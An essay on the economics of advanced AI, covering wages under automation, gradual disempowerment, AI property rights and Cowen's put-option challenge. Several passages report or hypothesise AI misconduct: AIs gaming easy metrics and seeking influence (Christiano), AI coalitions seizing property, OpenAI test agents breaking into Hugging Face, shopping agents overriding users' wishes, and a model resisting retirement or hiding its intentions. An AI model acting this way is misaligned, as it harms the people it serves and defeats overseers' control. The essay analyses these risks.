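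In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Steven Byrnes blames the words "labor" and "capital" for much of the confusion. Economists expect capital to be something people manufacture, which gets cheaper with experience and makes workers more productive. They expect more workers to create more demand, so a growing population doesn't run out of jobs. AGI would combine these properties, because a factory could produce it like a machine and it could find new things to do like a person. It could therefore also do the new jobs that automation is usually said to free people for.

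One reader objected that machines don't consume anything, so people would have to remain the final customers. Byrnes replied that an AI could spend money without wanting films or cars. An AI instructed to cure cancer would buy laboratories, much as Jeff Bezos spends his Amazon fortune on rockets. Another reader thought economists simply doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. Byrnes didn't accept that excuse, since people already worry about the climate in 2100.

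His complaint is fair about much of the commentary, but less so about the formal models of full automation, which mostly start from the assumptions he wants economists to make and derive the effect on wages.

### Why people may not be horses

In "You are not a horse", the economist Brian Albrecht argues that demand for labour would collapse only if none of the money people spent went to human workers at any point in the supply chain. When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and people would be replaced as horses were only if none of those things required human work.

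Albrecht calculates that if AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and the other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live music in which labour is at least 30 percent of the value, workers still receive at least 4.5 percent of all income (30 percent of 15 percent). He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on assuming the 15 and 30 percent figures. It is also a small share. If workers receive about 60 percent of income now, the economy would have to grow thirteenfold for 4.5 percent to be worth as much in total. That would take about 105 years at 2.5 percent annual growth, or 27 years at 10 percent.

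His historical evidence is better. In 1929, Americans spent most of their money on physical goods. About two thirds of their spending now goes to services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. Workers also receive 67 percent of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. But that software needed people to operate it, and AGI by definition wouldn't.

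Another reply is that engines and horses were nearly perfect substitutes, while AI and people aren't. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. An engine that could replace 20 horses at pulling a plough could replace roughly 20 at pulling a cart, but an AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers and only two plumbers. More AI then makes each person more productive, because people can concentrate on what they are relatively good at.

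This is true, but it doesn't guarantee a living. The cook can still end up earning $2 an hour even though the machine in the cooking example is far from a perfect substitute, replacing either five cooks or 50 contract drafters. Higher productivity doesn't help him if the price of his meals falls faster. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* has a similar gap. It points out that a radiologist should talk to patients and doctors while the AI reads scans, because the compute needed for those conversations could diagnose thousands of other scans. That protects the radiologist's pay only while there are enough scans worth reading to keep compute expensive.

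Workers are safer in jobs where customers want a person to do the work. Albrecht bases this on Alex Imas's research on "relational goods," whose value depends on the people involved. In experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others couldn't buy an identical one. Exclusivity added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to that of AI-made art. Imas expects spending to shift toward relational goods as AI makes everything else cheap. Albrecht also cites a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which found that rising incomes, rather than changes in prices, explain more than 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services.

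Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht considers his best opponent, doubts that the taste for human work will last. He expects AI to keep inventing new products that compete for the same money. Coca-Cola once sold half the soft drinks in its market, and its original drink now has less than a fifth, though plenty of people still like it. AI's new products will also compete with concerts for people's time. The experiments can't settle the disagreement between Imas and Trammell, because they measure what people will pay for art today, when it has few such competitors.

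### Wages if machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation they take. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. New jobs don't offer an escape in this model, because a new job just combines old tasks in a new way. The economy needs all the tasks, and extra output from one is a poor replacement for another. In their calibration, output is

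*A* ÷ (*s*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *s*)² ÷ *L*),

where *s* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more worker.

The formula holds as long as workers are scarce. Once *s* rises above *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*), there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everybody. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine earns. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, and today's wage set at 100, the model gives these wages:

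| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with today's capital | Wage with three times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (today) | 100 | 168 |
| 70% | 83 | 204 |
| 80% | 44 | 191 |
| 90% | 36 | 76 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

With today's capital stock, wages reach their lowest point when almost a fifth of tasks can still be done only by people. More capital delays the fall in wages, because having more machines increases the demand for people to do what machines can't. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

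They simulate four versions of the race. In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always remain, and both output and wages grow by about 2 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) links the two timetables to the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave for the arrival of AGI. In the last scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but many harder tasks remain. Capital catches up around the ninth year, and wages start growing again.

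Faster automation can make wages grow faster, provided that some tasks always remain for workers. In the same calibration, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually, and by 18 percent a year if they take over 9 percent. If machines take over 18 percent or more of the remaining tasks each year, wages stop growing.

Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also speeds up research, productivity rises, and wages can soar even after full automation. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages fall to what a machine earns, even in the business-as-usual scenario. When that resource takes 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and reach their lowest point after 25. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter eventually, but they didn't model them together.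 Society could also reserve some work for people, such as the work of judges or priests. Enough of these jobs, which Korinek and Suh call nostalgic, would keep wages growing.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to a world where compute can do any kind of work at some finite cost and the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. He finds that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, even where people had a comparative advantage. If people kept one bottleneck to themselves, their output there would stay fixed while everything else grew, holding back the whole economy, so it would become profitable to put some compute into that work.

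From that point on, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute it would take to replace her at her most demanding job. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, so nobody replaces them. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy.

Labour's share of income can't exceed human brains' share of all computing power, counting both brains and computers. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. Labour's share would be at most half once computers matched human brains, and at most 1 percent once they had 100 times as much computing power. Second Thoughts estimates that the computing power of AI chips has grown at a rate of about a thousandfold every five years since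 2022. If compute kept growing at that rate, computers would catch up with brains in roughly a decade, but wages would follow this path only if AGI also existed.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, carry on as before and earn more. This guarantee holds even in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse, because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. On the table's scale, a worker in Korinek and Suh's model who earns 100 before full automation earns 36 afterwards, which is exactly what she would earn with no machines.

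The proof also assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and Restrepo admits that the argument fails if the zone has to outbid the AI economy for them. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, which helps workers only if they own some of the land.

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares no automation with full automation, while the real economy would start from partial automation. They also disagree with him about the human touch. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for its absence, since few parents would refuse a brilliant AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked human warmth. Thompson and colleagues reply that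 people watch sport because the athletes are human. Both examples are convincing, and they suggest that the human touch will protect some jobs but not most.

Slower growth in the supply of compute would delay all this. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly gain in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent by 2015–18, though AI chips have kept improving for longer. In Restrepo's model, a shortage of compute also makes the change easier on workers, because automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation is held back by algorithms instead, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of one group of workers while others temporarily earn large premiums.

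### Cowen's human bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen expects human labor to stay scarce for a long time. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to America's annual growth. The world has gained many potential researchers and inventors over the decades, he noted, yet American growth was faster in the 1960s than in recent years. He took this to show that talent is valuable but getting things done is still difficult.

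Cowen's estimate has barely moved since. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), his keynote that year said "human bottlenecks" would limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2 percent to 2.5. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he stresses that the figure is "very much a guess" and that it doesn't come from pessimism about the models. Over 50 years, an income of $80,000 grows to about $215,000 at 2 percent and $275,000 at 2.5.

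Suppose AI does a share of all work at no cost, people do the rest no faster than before, and workers whose tasks disappear move to the remaining ones. If AI takes over half the work, output doubles, which over 20 years adds 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. To add the half point a year that Cowen guesses over the same period, AI would have to take over only about 9 percent of the work. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't produce growth as low as Cowen's guess. Organisations would also have to adopt AI slowly, or most work would have to stay out of its reach.

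Slow adoption is plausible. A hospital can try a chatbot in an afternoon, but reorganising around one and resolving the questions of liability takes years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a Journal of Economic Perspectives article that also forecasts only a modest contribution to growth in the medium term. The comparison with human researchers is weaker. A talented engineer abroad has to find an employer, get a visa or start a company before an American firm benefits, while an AI can start work at that firm the day it is released.

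Workers benefit from a bottleneck because those who do the work that limits everything else can charge for it. This is why wages keep rising in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Cowen therefore expects many new jobs in running experiments and gathering data for AI, and no mass unemployment. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Cowen considers adjustment the harder problem. Smith also worries about adjustment, because if AI took over medicine for ten years and were then shifted to more valuable work, people might need human doctors again after the medical schools had declined.

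Cowen and Restrepo don't really contradict each other. Cowen describes the next few decades, when people are the bottleneck, and Restrepo describes a time when growth no longer depends on them. Neither claims to know when that second period would begin.

### The job figures so far

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford track young workers in their study "Canaries in the Coal Mine." In their August 2026 update, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement.

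By contrast, a Danish study found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, even in exposed occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 such occupations to official records, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much on their own.

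The Stanford gap may have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and companies that cut back often stop hiring beginners first. A gap between two groups also doesn't show that total employment fell, because some of the young people who would have become programmers are working elsewhere.

Better data wouldn't settle the long-run question either. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so a healthy labour market today fits both that scenario and business as usual. Similarly, the number of American horses grew more than sixfold between 1840 and 1920, while railways were spreading across the country. A bad year for young programmers wouldn't show that people are running out of things to do, since wages in one occupation can fall while total wages rise. In Restrepo's model, when automation reaches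 a task that workers can still leave for another, their wages fall at the same rate as the price of compute, then recover as they move. If wages across many occupations began to follow the price of compute and never recovered, that would be a more telling sign that workers had no other tasks to move to.

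## Could people lose control in a market economy run largely by AI?

People who stop earning wages lose bargaining power as well as income. They can't strike and they pay little tax, so an employer or government can ignore them without losing anything it needs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI ever rebelled.

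### Gradual disempowerment

Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on human work matters more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. A system that treats people badly enough runs short of workers, soldiers or believers. If AI can do the work, that limit disappears. Every manager or official who hands a job to AI may be making a sensible choice, and those who refuse tend to lose out to those who don't.

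Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI replaces the workers, most people lose the income that gave firms a reason to serve them. This process can start before AI is able to do the work, because students and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people easier to replace.

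In a mild case, people could lose control while staying comfortable and perhaps even getting richer. They would make a shrinking share of the decisions, and most production would eventually serve purposes that have little to do with them. In a worse case, AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford necessities, even while the economy boomed.

The cultural channel concerns which ideas survive. An idea that ruins the community that believes in it usually dies out with that community, but AI systems that write, spread and read ideas could keep it going without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data. Later models from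 other companies would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from reappearing, which is about what a free-market economist would expect when customers dislike something.

The political risk is more worrying. States need their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes already answer less to their citizens. Suppose a government collects $30 billion a year in taxes from its workers. Cutting their schools and suppressing their protests would save it $10 billion, but strikes and emigration would then cost it $20 billion in lost taxes, so it does neither. If AI companies pay the $30 billion instead, the same measures would save $10 billion without reducing tax revenue. Automating the police would also remove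 the officers who could refuse to carry out the repression.

Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with using one system to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for instance, people would regain their incomes but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The researchers admit that nobody, themselves included, has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this loss of control.

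*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a big assumption, because people who are losing their livelihoods can still vote for years before their votes stop mattering, and they might ban AI from many jobs or wreck the data centres.

The economic argument also has a gap, because falling wages don't by themselves stop firms from making what people want. If human shareholders receive the profits and spend them, firms will still produce what people want, though perhaps for far fewer people. Production would stop serving human wishes altogether only if AI systems came to own much of the economy, or ran it for owners who couldn't tell what the systems were doing.

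### Hanson's lawful capitalism

Robin Hanson doubts that either would end in disaster. He gives his fullest account in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), which Tyler Cowen recommended on Marginal Revolution as "common sense throughout".

Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with several close competitors in every field. He expects change to be rapid but mostly gradual. The makers and customers of an AI in effect choose its values when they decide what behaviour to pay for. They also suffer most of the losses when it misbehaves, so they have good reason to test it in unusual situations. The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from their firms, which usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. He also isn't very worried about AI propaganda, because teams of advertisers have long been able to outwit any individual, and people cope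 by listening to rival persuaders and asking others whom to believe.

Hanson thinks people would lose little if AIs revolted only to free themselves. Anyone can copy an AI, so competition would keep AI wages close to the cost of running one, and owning AIs wouldn't be worth much. He advises against enslaving any that might resent it. He takes the threat of a "grabby" revolution more seriously. In that case, a coalition of AIs would seize everyone else's property. But people could do this too. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings. In his view, economists think fear of punishment does more than kindness to stop them. Workers should also fear that one successful grab would make a second easier, with themselves as the victims.

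Hanson concedes, though, that people could lose wealth and control. He divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need, and everyone else, a group that includes almost everyone today. If AI took over the economy suddenly, which he thinks is possible but not most likely, this last group would lose most of their wealth and their ability to earn a living. "Unless sufficient charity were to be made available," he writes, "most humans might starve." Even in a peaceful and gradual transition, AIs might slowly accumulate most of the wealth, and people could live comfortably but no longer run their civilisation.

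Hanson and Kulveit's team both think people could end up rich but sidelined. Kulveit's team calls that an enormous loss of human potential. Hanson points out that the AIs might have earned their position fairly, under the same rules that decide which people run things now. Economists can't settle this disagreement with a model, because it depends on whether one cares who is in charge or only how well people live.

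His confidence in testing looks less justified than it did in 2023, because OpenAI was running a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company. But the damage was limited, as he would have predicted. He also remains sceptical of sudden jumps, as his doubts about METR's findings at Anthropic show.

### How much can a clever agent take?

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A landlord who can't watch her property manager may pay for 40 hours of work and get 30. The pay for the other 10 hours is an agency rent, a gain the agent gets because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

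Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that AI could make such problems catastrophic. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A company's AI might raise profits by manipulating customers, and a police force's AI might cut complaints by creating a false sense of security. Each system would look successful while people gradually lost control over society's direction. Some systems might also seek influence for its own sake and eventually stop obeying.

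Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias) that the large economic literature on agents doesn't support this. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, agents can hide more of what they do, results are noisy, an agent is hard to replace, or agents can easily collude. They haven't found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. They usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely clever, yet still predict modest rents. Hanson asks whether a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would do worse, on average, by choosing abler ones. He thinks anyone who says AI is different should have to show why.

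This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone ruins the principal. But the models generally assume that somebody will enforce the contract, which is in doubt if AIs run the police and the courts. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, took the throne within three months, and nobody knows for certain what happened to the boy. Richard didn't need to be a genius to do this, only to have soldiers who obeyed him instead of the king. One case doesn't refute a claim about averages, but a civilisation may get only one chance to choose the AIs it entrusts with power.

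Even modest agency rents can add up. Suppose people own all the capital at first, and it earns 10 percent a year. Their AI agents keep a tenth of that income and people spend four tenths of it, so human wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The agents spend nothing and reinvest at the full 10 percent. After about 39 years the agents own half of all the capital, although people are more than six times as rich as when they started. If people also reinvested all the income left to them, the agents would take about 76 years to reach half. The law could forbid AIs to own anything, but an AI that controls a company's money may not need to own it.

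There is little experimental evidence. In a comment under Hanson's post, a reader described a 2023 study in which Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents built on both models overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its training. These results don't suggest that more capable models do more to exploit the people they act for, but the task was small and both models are now old.

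### Would AI have a reason to attack?

The economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for calm. At a conference on the economics of advanced AI, he met many people who feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone to avoid being switched off. He replied that people value AI too much to slow it down, so they won't threaten a superintelligence either, and it won't need to kill them. The danger would return only if AI stopped being economically valuable to people. He thinks malicious humans armed with AI are a bigger worry and will come first.

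One problem is that people may value AI in general and still threaten a particular AI. Companies often retire old models, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. If a model cared about its own survival, knowing that its successors would probably do well would not reassure it much.

Gans's premise also supports the case for gradual disempowerment. If AI is too valuable for people ever to switch off, they have already lost much of their ability to change course. Gans answered "have you seen those humans?" when people asked whether he would really be content to have a superintelligence rule him.

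His argument also covers only self-defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out a motive that has nothing to do with fear ten years before the current quarrel, in an exchange with Bryan Caplan. Caplan had listed several disasters that he considered unlikely, hostile AI among them. He challenged selective pessimists to explain why the disaster that kept them awake was so much more convincing than the ones that didn't. Yudkowsky answered in March 2016 by asking which of these statements Caplan denied:

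- Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever AI isn't automatically kind.
- Most goals give an AI a reason to gather resources and to hide its intentions. An AI that only wants paperclips needn't hate people to see them as raw material.
- AI may improve very quickly and end up far more capable than people.
- Taken together, these make hostile AI a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

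He added that the problem would be hard to solve because, as with a probe to Neptune, nobody could make repairs after launch. To Caplan's point that technology has nearly always turned out well, he replied that a good record doesn't stop an asteroid, because gravity is a deeper regularity than two thousand years of rising living standards.

The asteroid comparison works only for people who trust the theory of how AI behaves about as much as they trust gravity, and Yudkowsky admitted that many wouldn't. A reader who had bet him $10 against $1,000 that AI wouldn't destroy the world replied that real AIs, raised by people in a human world, wouldn't pursue a single goal. Hanson would answer the second statement by saying that an AI that wants resources can usually get them more easily by trading than by fighting, at least while the law holds. He clearly doubts the third statement too.

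But Caplan could be right about all of this and still not have answered Kulveit and colleagues. Their scenario requires only that the economy can do without people, not that AI is hostile or that its capabilities leap suddenly.

### An efficient economy can let people starve

The first welfare theorem is no help to such people, because it implies that trade wastes nothing, not that everyone will have enough to live on. Imagine an economy of two people. Ann owns all the land and a set of farming robots, which bring in 100 sacks of grain a year after costs. Ben owns nothing but can work. A year of his labour would save Ann two sacks in robot repairs, so she will pay him at most two, but he needs five to survive.

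| Outcome | Ann's grain | Ben's grain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trade freely | 100 sacks | None, and he starves | 100 sacks |
| Ben works and Ann gives him three sacks extra | 97 sacks | 5 sacks | 102 sacks |
| Ben works and owns 3 percent of the farm | 97 sacks | 5 sacks | 102 sacks |

The first outcome is efficient, even though it produces less grain, because nobody can save Ben without leaving Ann with three fewer sacks. The other two are also efficient. Ann may save Ben because she likes him, but then he survives because of her kindness rather than the market.

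Textbook market models rule out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a bad trade, everyone then survives with trade too. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, Coles and Hammond (1993) drop this assumption, which is false almost everywhere, and prove that the standard theorems still hold with small changes, so starvation in their model is not a market failure in the usual sense.

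In the main example, farmers differ only in how much land they own, and growing a crop takes land and labour in fixed proportions. Suppose, for instance, that everyone needs one sack of food and can do enough work to grow two. There is enough land to grow one and a half sacks per person, and 40 percent of people own none of it. The land could feed everyone with half a sack per person to spare. But there isn't enough land to keep everyone fully employed, so if they all survived, competition for jobs would push the wage to zero. Instead, a quarter of the population starves. The landless people who find work earn exactly one sack each, and the harvest is as large as it would have been if everyone had lived.

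In this example, dividing the land equally saves everybody. So does taxing rents from land and either paying everyone the same amount or using the money to buy food and hand it out. Subsidising food has no effect, because producers' prices rise by the full subsidy, the taxes that pay for it take the gain away, and the hungry face the same prices as before. The failure of the subsidy depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour, but the success of dividing land and making equal payments suggests why economists who fear mass unemployment talk about ownership and cash payments.

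Ben can't withdraw to a zone without AI, as Restrepo's workers can, because he has nowhere to farm. But if better robots raise Ann's income to 10,000 sacks, giving Ben the three sacks he lacks would take only 0.03 percent of it. An economy rich enough to make human work worthless could probably support everyone with a tiny share of its output, unless the price of land or energy rises just as fast. It's less clear who would own that share, or who could make the owners give it up.

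### Who will own the machines?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would make ownership far more unequal. Thomas Piketty claimed that the rich get ever richer because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but would be right under full automation. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as long as capital needs people to operate it, accumulating more of it lowers its return and raises wages. Robots that need no human operators would stay useful however many there were, so the share of income that goes to owners would rise toward 100 percent.

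The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. About half of poorer families' wealth is in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

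If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel think about 0.95 is a more realistic starting point. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would then keep growing, because the rich can invest in private companies that small savers can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel think that unless the rich become unusually generous, essentially the only way to stop this is a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital.

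People can grow richer even as inequality becomes extreme. In the example of the AI agents, people's share of the capital halved while their wealth grew more than sixfold. A family that saves less than its neighbours can likewise grow richer while its share shrinks. The concern is for people who start with no capital, because they have nothing to earn a return on. Wars and spendthrift heirs also tend to break up fortunes. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this, but they suspect that a more stable world, and AI that carries out a dead founder's instructions exactly, could keep fortunes intact.

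Hanson proposes "robots-took-most-jobs insurance," which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that do well in an AI economy, but only if AI suddenly took most jobs. If a bundle of these assets would be worth $1 million in that event, and buyers thought the event had a 10 percent chance of happening, a claim on the bundle should cost roughly $100,000, ignoring interest and the seller's costs. That would be a cheap way to insure a family or a charity's beneficiaries, and it wouldn't depend on whether the AI companies were in a country willing to tax them. But someone would have to buy the policy for people who have no savings, and the seller would have to pay up in a world where its policyholders have lost their bargaining power.

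### Would AI respect human property?

Shares and insurance policies have value only while others honour them, and Guive Assadi thinks AI systems would do so. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that property has survived under very different regimes, from the Roman Republic to modern China, and that even the Soviet Union allowed some of it. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues, like Hanson, that AIs that robbed people would have to fear being robbed next.

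Whether this fear would be enough to stop AIs from taking people's wealth depends partly on how much people own. Suppose AIs own 80 percent of all wealth and could seize the other 20 percent, but doing so might set a precedent that leads stronger AIs to take everything from them later. Leaving violence and morality aside, the seizure is profitable only if the chance of that is below 20 percent. If people owned only 1 percent, the chance would have to be below 1 percent. People might therefore be safer owning a smaller share, because AIs would gain less by taking it.

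The interview also discusses the hardest case for this argument, the fate of the Tasmanians. British settlers in nineteenth-century Tasmania took the Aboriginal people's land and killed or drove out nearly all of them, while the settlers' own deeds and contracts stayed secure. The settlers had little reason to think they would be next, since everyone could see who was a settler and who wasn't. If AIs can tell just as easily who is human, robbing people sets no precedent for robbing AIs. Human property would be safer if AIs and people held shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts, because it would be hard to void one group's claims without damaging the other's.

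Letting AIs own property might help, since it would give them a stake in the rules. But it would also let them save, and in the earlier example they came to own half of everything by saving.

### Voters the state doesn't need

A capital tax or a basic income needs a government willing to adopt it, and the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) why a government might be unwilling. He argues that the rich and powerful have always needed other people's labour, and that advanced countries built their welfare states to head off socialist revolutions. Once machines can work and fight, elites would have little reason to pay for public schools, let alone a basic income. A few AI companies might even be able to discipline a country by cutting off its access to their AI. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome, and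 adds that the rich might come to see no reason for the masses to exist.

It isn't clear that people lose political power as soon as they stop being useful. Retired people do little paid work and seldom serve as soldiers, yet politicians court them. Part of the reason is that workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas nobody expects to become the owner of an AI company. But retired people also vote, and a politician who needs 51 percent of the vote can't ignore most of the population.

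Norway is the best counterexample to the argument from oil. It had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. It put much of the money into a public fund that invests around the world. Countries where rulers gained control of the oil before they were accountable to voters have mostly done worse. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its success can't show how democracy would fare in a state that needed none of them. It does suggest that rights and ownership last better when people secure them before the new wealth arrives, while they can still influence the government.

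## Do financial markets expect a catastrophe?

Free-market economists usually trust prices more than opinions, because an investor who is wrong loses money and a pundit mostly doesn't. Investors can be wrong together, as they were about American mortgages in 2007, but anyone who sees the mistake early can profit from it. Tyler Cowen asks why so few people who predict an AI disaster are trying to do so.

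### Cowen's put options

Cowen made the challenge concrete in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He told worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give the holder the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. He advised choosing options with a fixed price far below the market price and keeping the rest of their savings in ordinary investments.

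Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share fund trades at $100, and a one-year put with a fixed price of $50 costs 50 cents. An investor who fears a crash spends $5,000 on 10,000 of these puts. If the fund stays above $50 all year, she loses the $5,000. If it crashes to $30, she can buy at $30 and sell at $50, which earns her $20 on each put, or $200,000 in all. She breaks even on average if the chance of a crash that deep is one in 40 each year.

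An investor who buys puts doesn't need to know when the crash will come, because she can buy new ones every year. If the fund doubles first, she can buy the next year's puts with a strike price of $100, so her protection rises with the market. An investor who borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, could go bankrupt during the same boom.

Cowen argues that people who bet on catastrophe could usually collect before it happened, because most of the bad scenarios pass through periods of great worry, when "you can cash in on your puts well before everyone dies". An investor could sell her puts before the fund reached $50, since frightened buyers would pay more for them. Cowen is unimpressed by worriers who own shares in AI companies, because someone completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on those shares.

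### Do the replies work?

The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, and the bet would be pointless if AI killed everyone instead. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay out if the whole market rises sharply. In his view, the investors who would disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little embarrassing that their advice looks so much like an AI optimist's.

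These replies explain why someone worried about a catastrophe would own shares, but not why she wouldn't also own put options. Cowen's proposal already allows for a boom, since she would keep most of her money in the market.

The Economist replied in September, in an article that the Hindustan Times also ran as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. It argued that there is little point in buying protection from firms that won't be around to pay. That is true of extinction, but Cowen is talking about the crises that come before it. American clearing houses, which guarantee exchange-traded options, kept paying through the crash of 2008. AIG, which had sold default protection through private contracts, needed a government rescue to honour them. The article also suggests buying default protection on regional banks that hackers might attack, and there the risk that the seller fails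 is greater than with exchange-traded options.

The Economist also argued that nobody can quantify the threat, which is one reason insurers are excluding AI from their policies. But someone worried about AI can still buy puts, which exchanges already price. Cowen thinks that if markets are bad at pricing such risks, she has even more reason to buy, but this follows only if the puts are too cheap. Historically, investors have paid more for protection against crashes than the crashes justified. At the invented prices above, she should expect to lose money unless she thinks a crash that deep has at least a 22 percent chance of happening within ten years.

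The replies that do address Cowen's argument deny that share prices would crash before a catastrophe. On the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan initially sided with Cowen. He argued that someone who worries about AI but won't bet on it must believe both that she is right and that she can't convince anyone else in time, because prices would move if she did. But he conceded that somebody who expects AI to kill everyone with no detectable warning has no bet to make, and added that nobody could test such a belief.

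Share prices might also stay high while people slowly lose control. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, profits could soar as wages disappeared, and the puts would expire worthless every year. Even a visible crisis need not hurt shares. OpenAI sought a much higher valuation despite the Hugging Face break-in. The Economist reported that fear of AI hacking had helped the share price of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security firm, more than double in six months.

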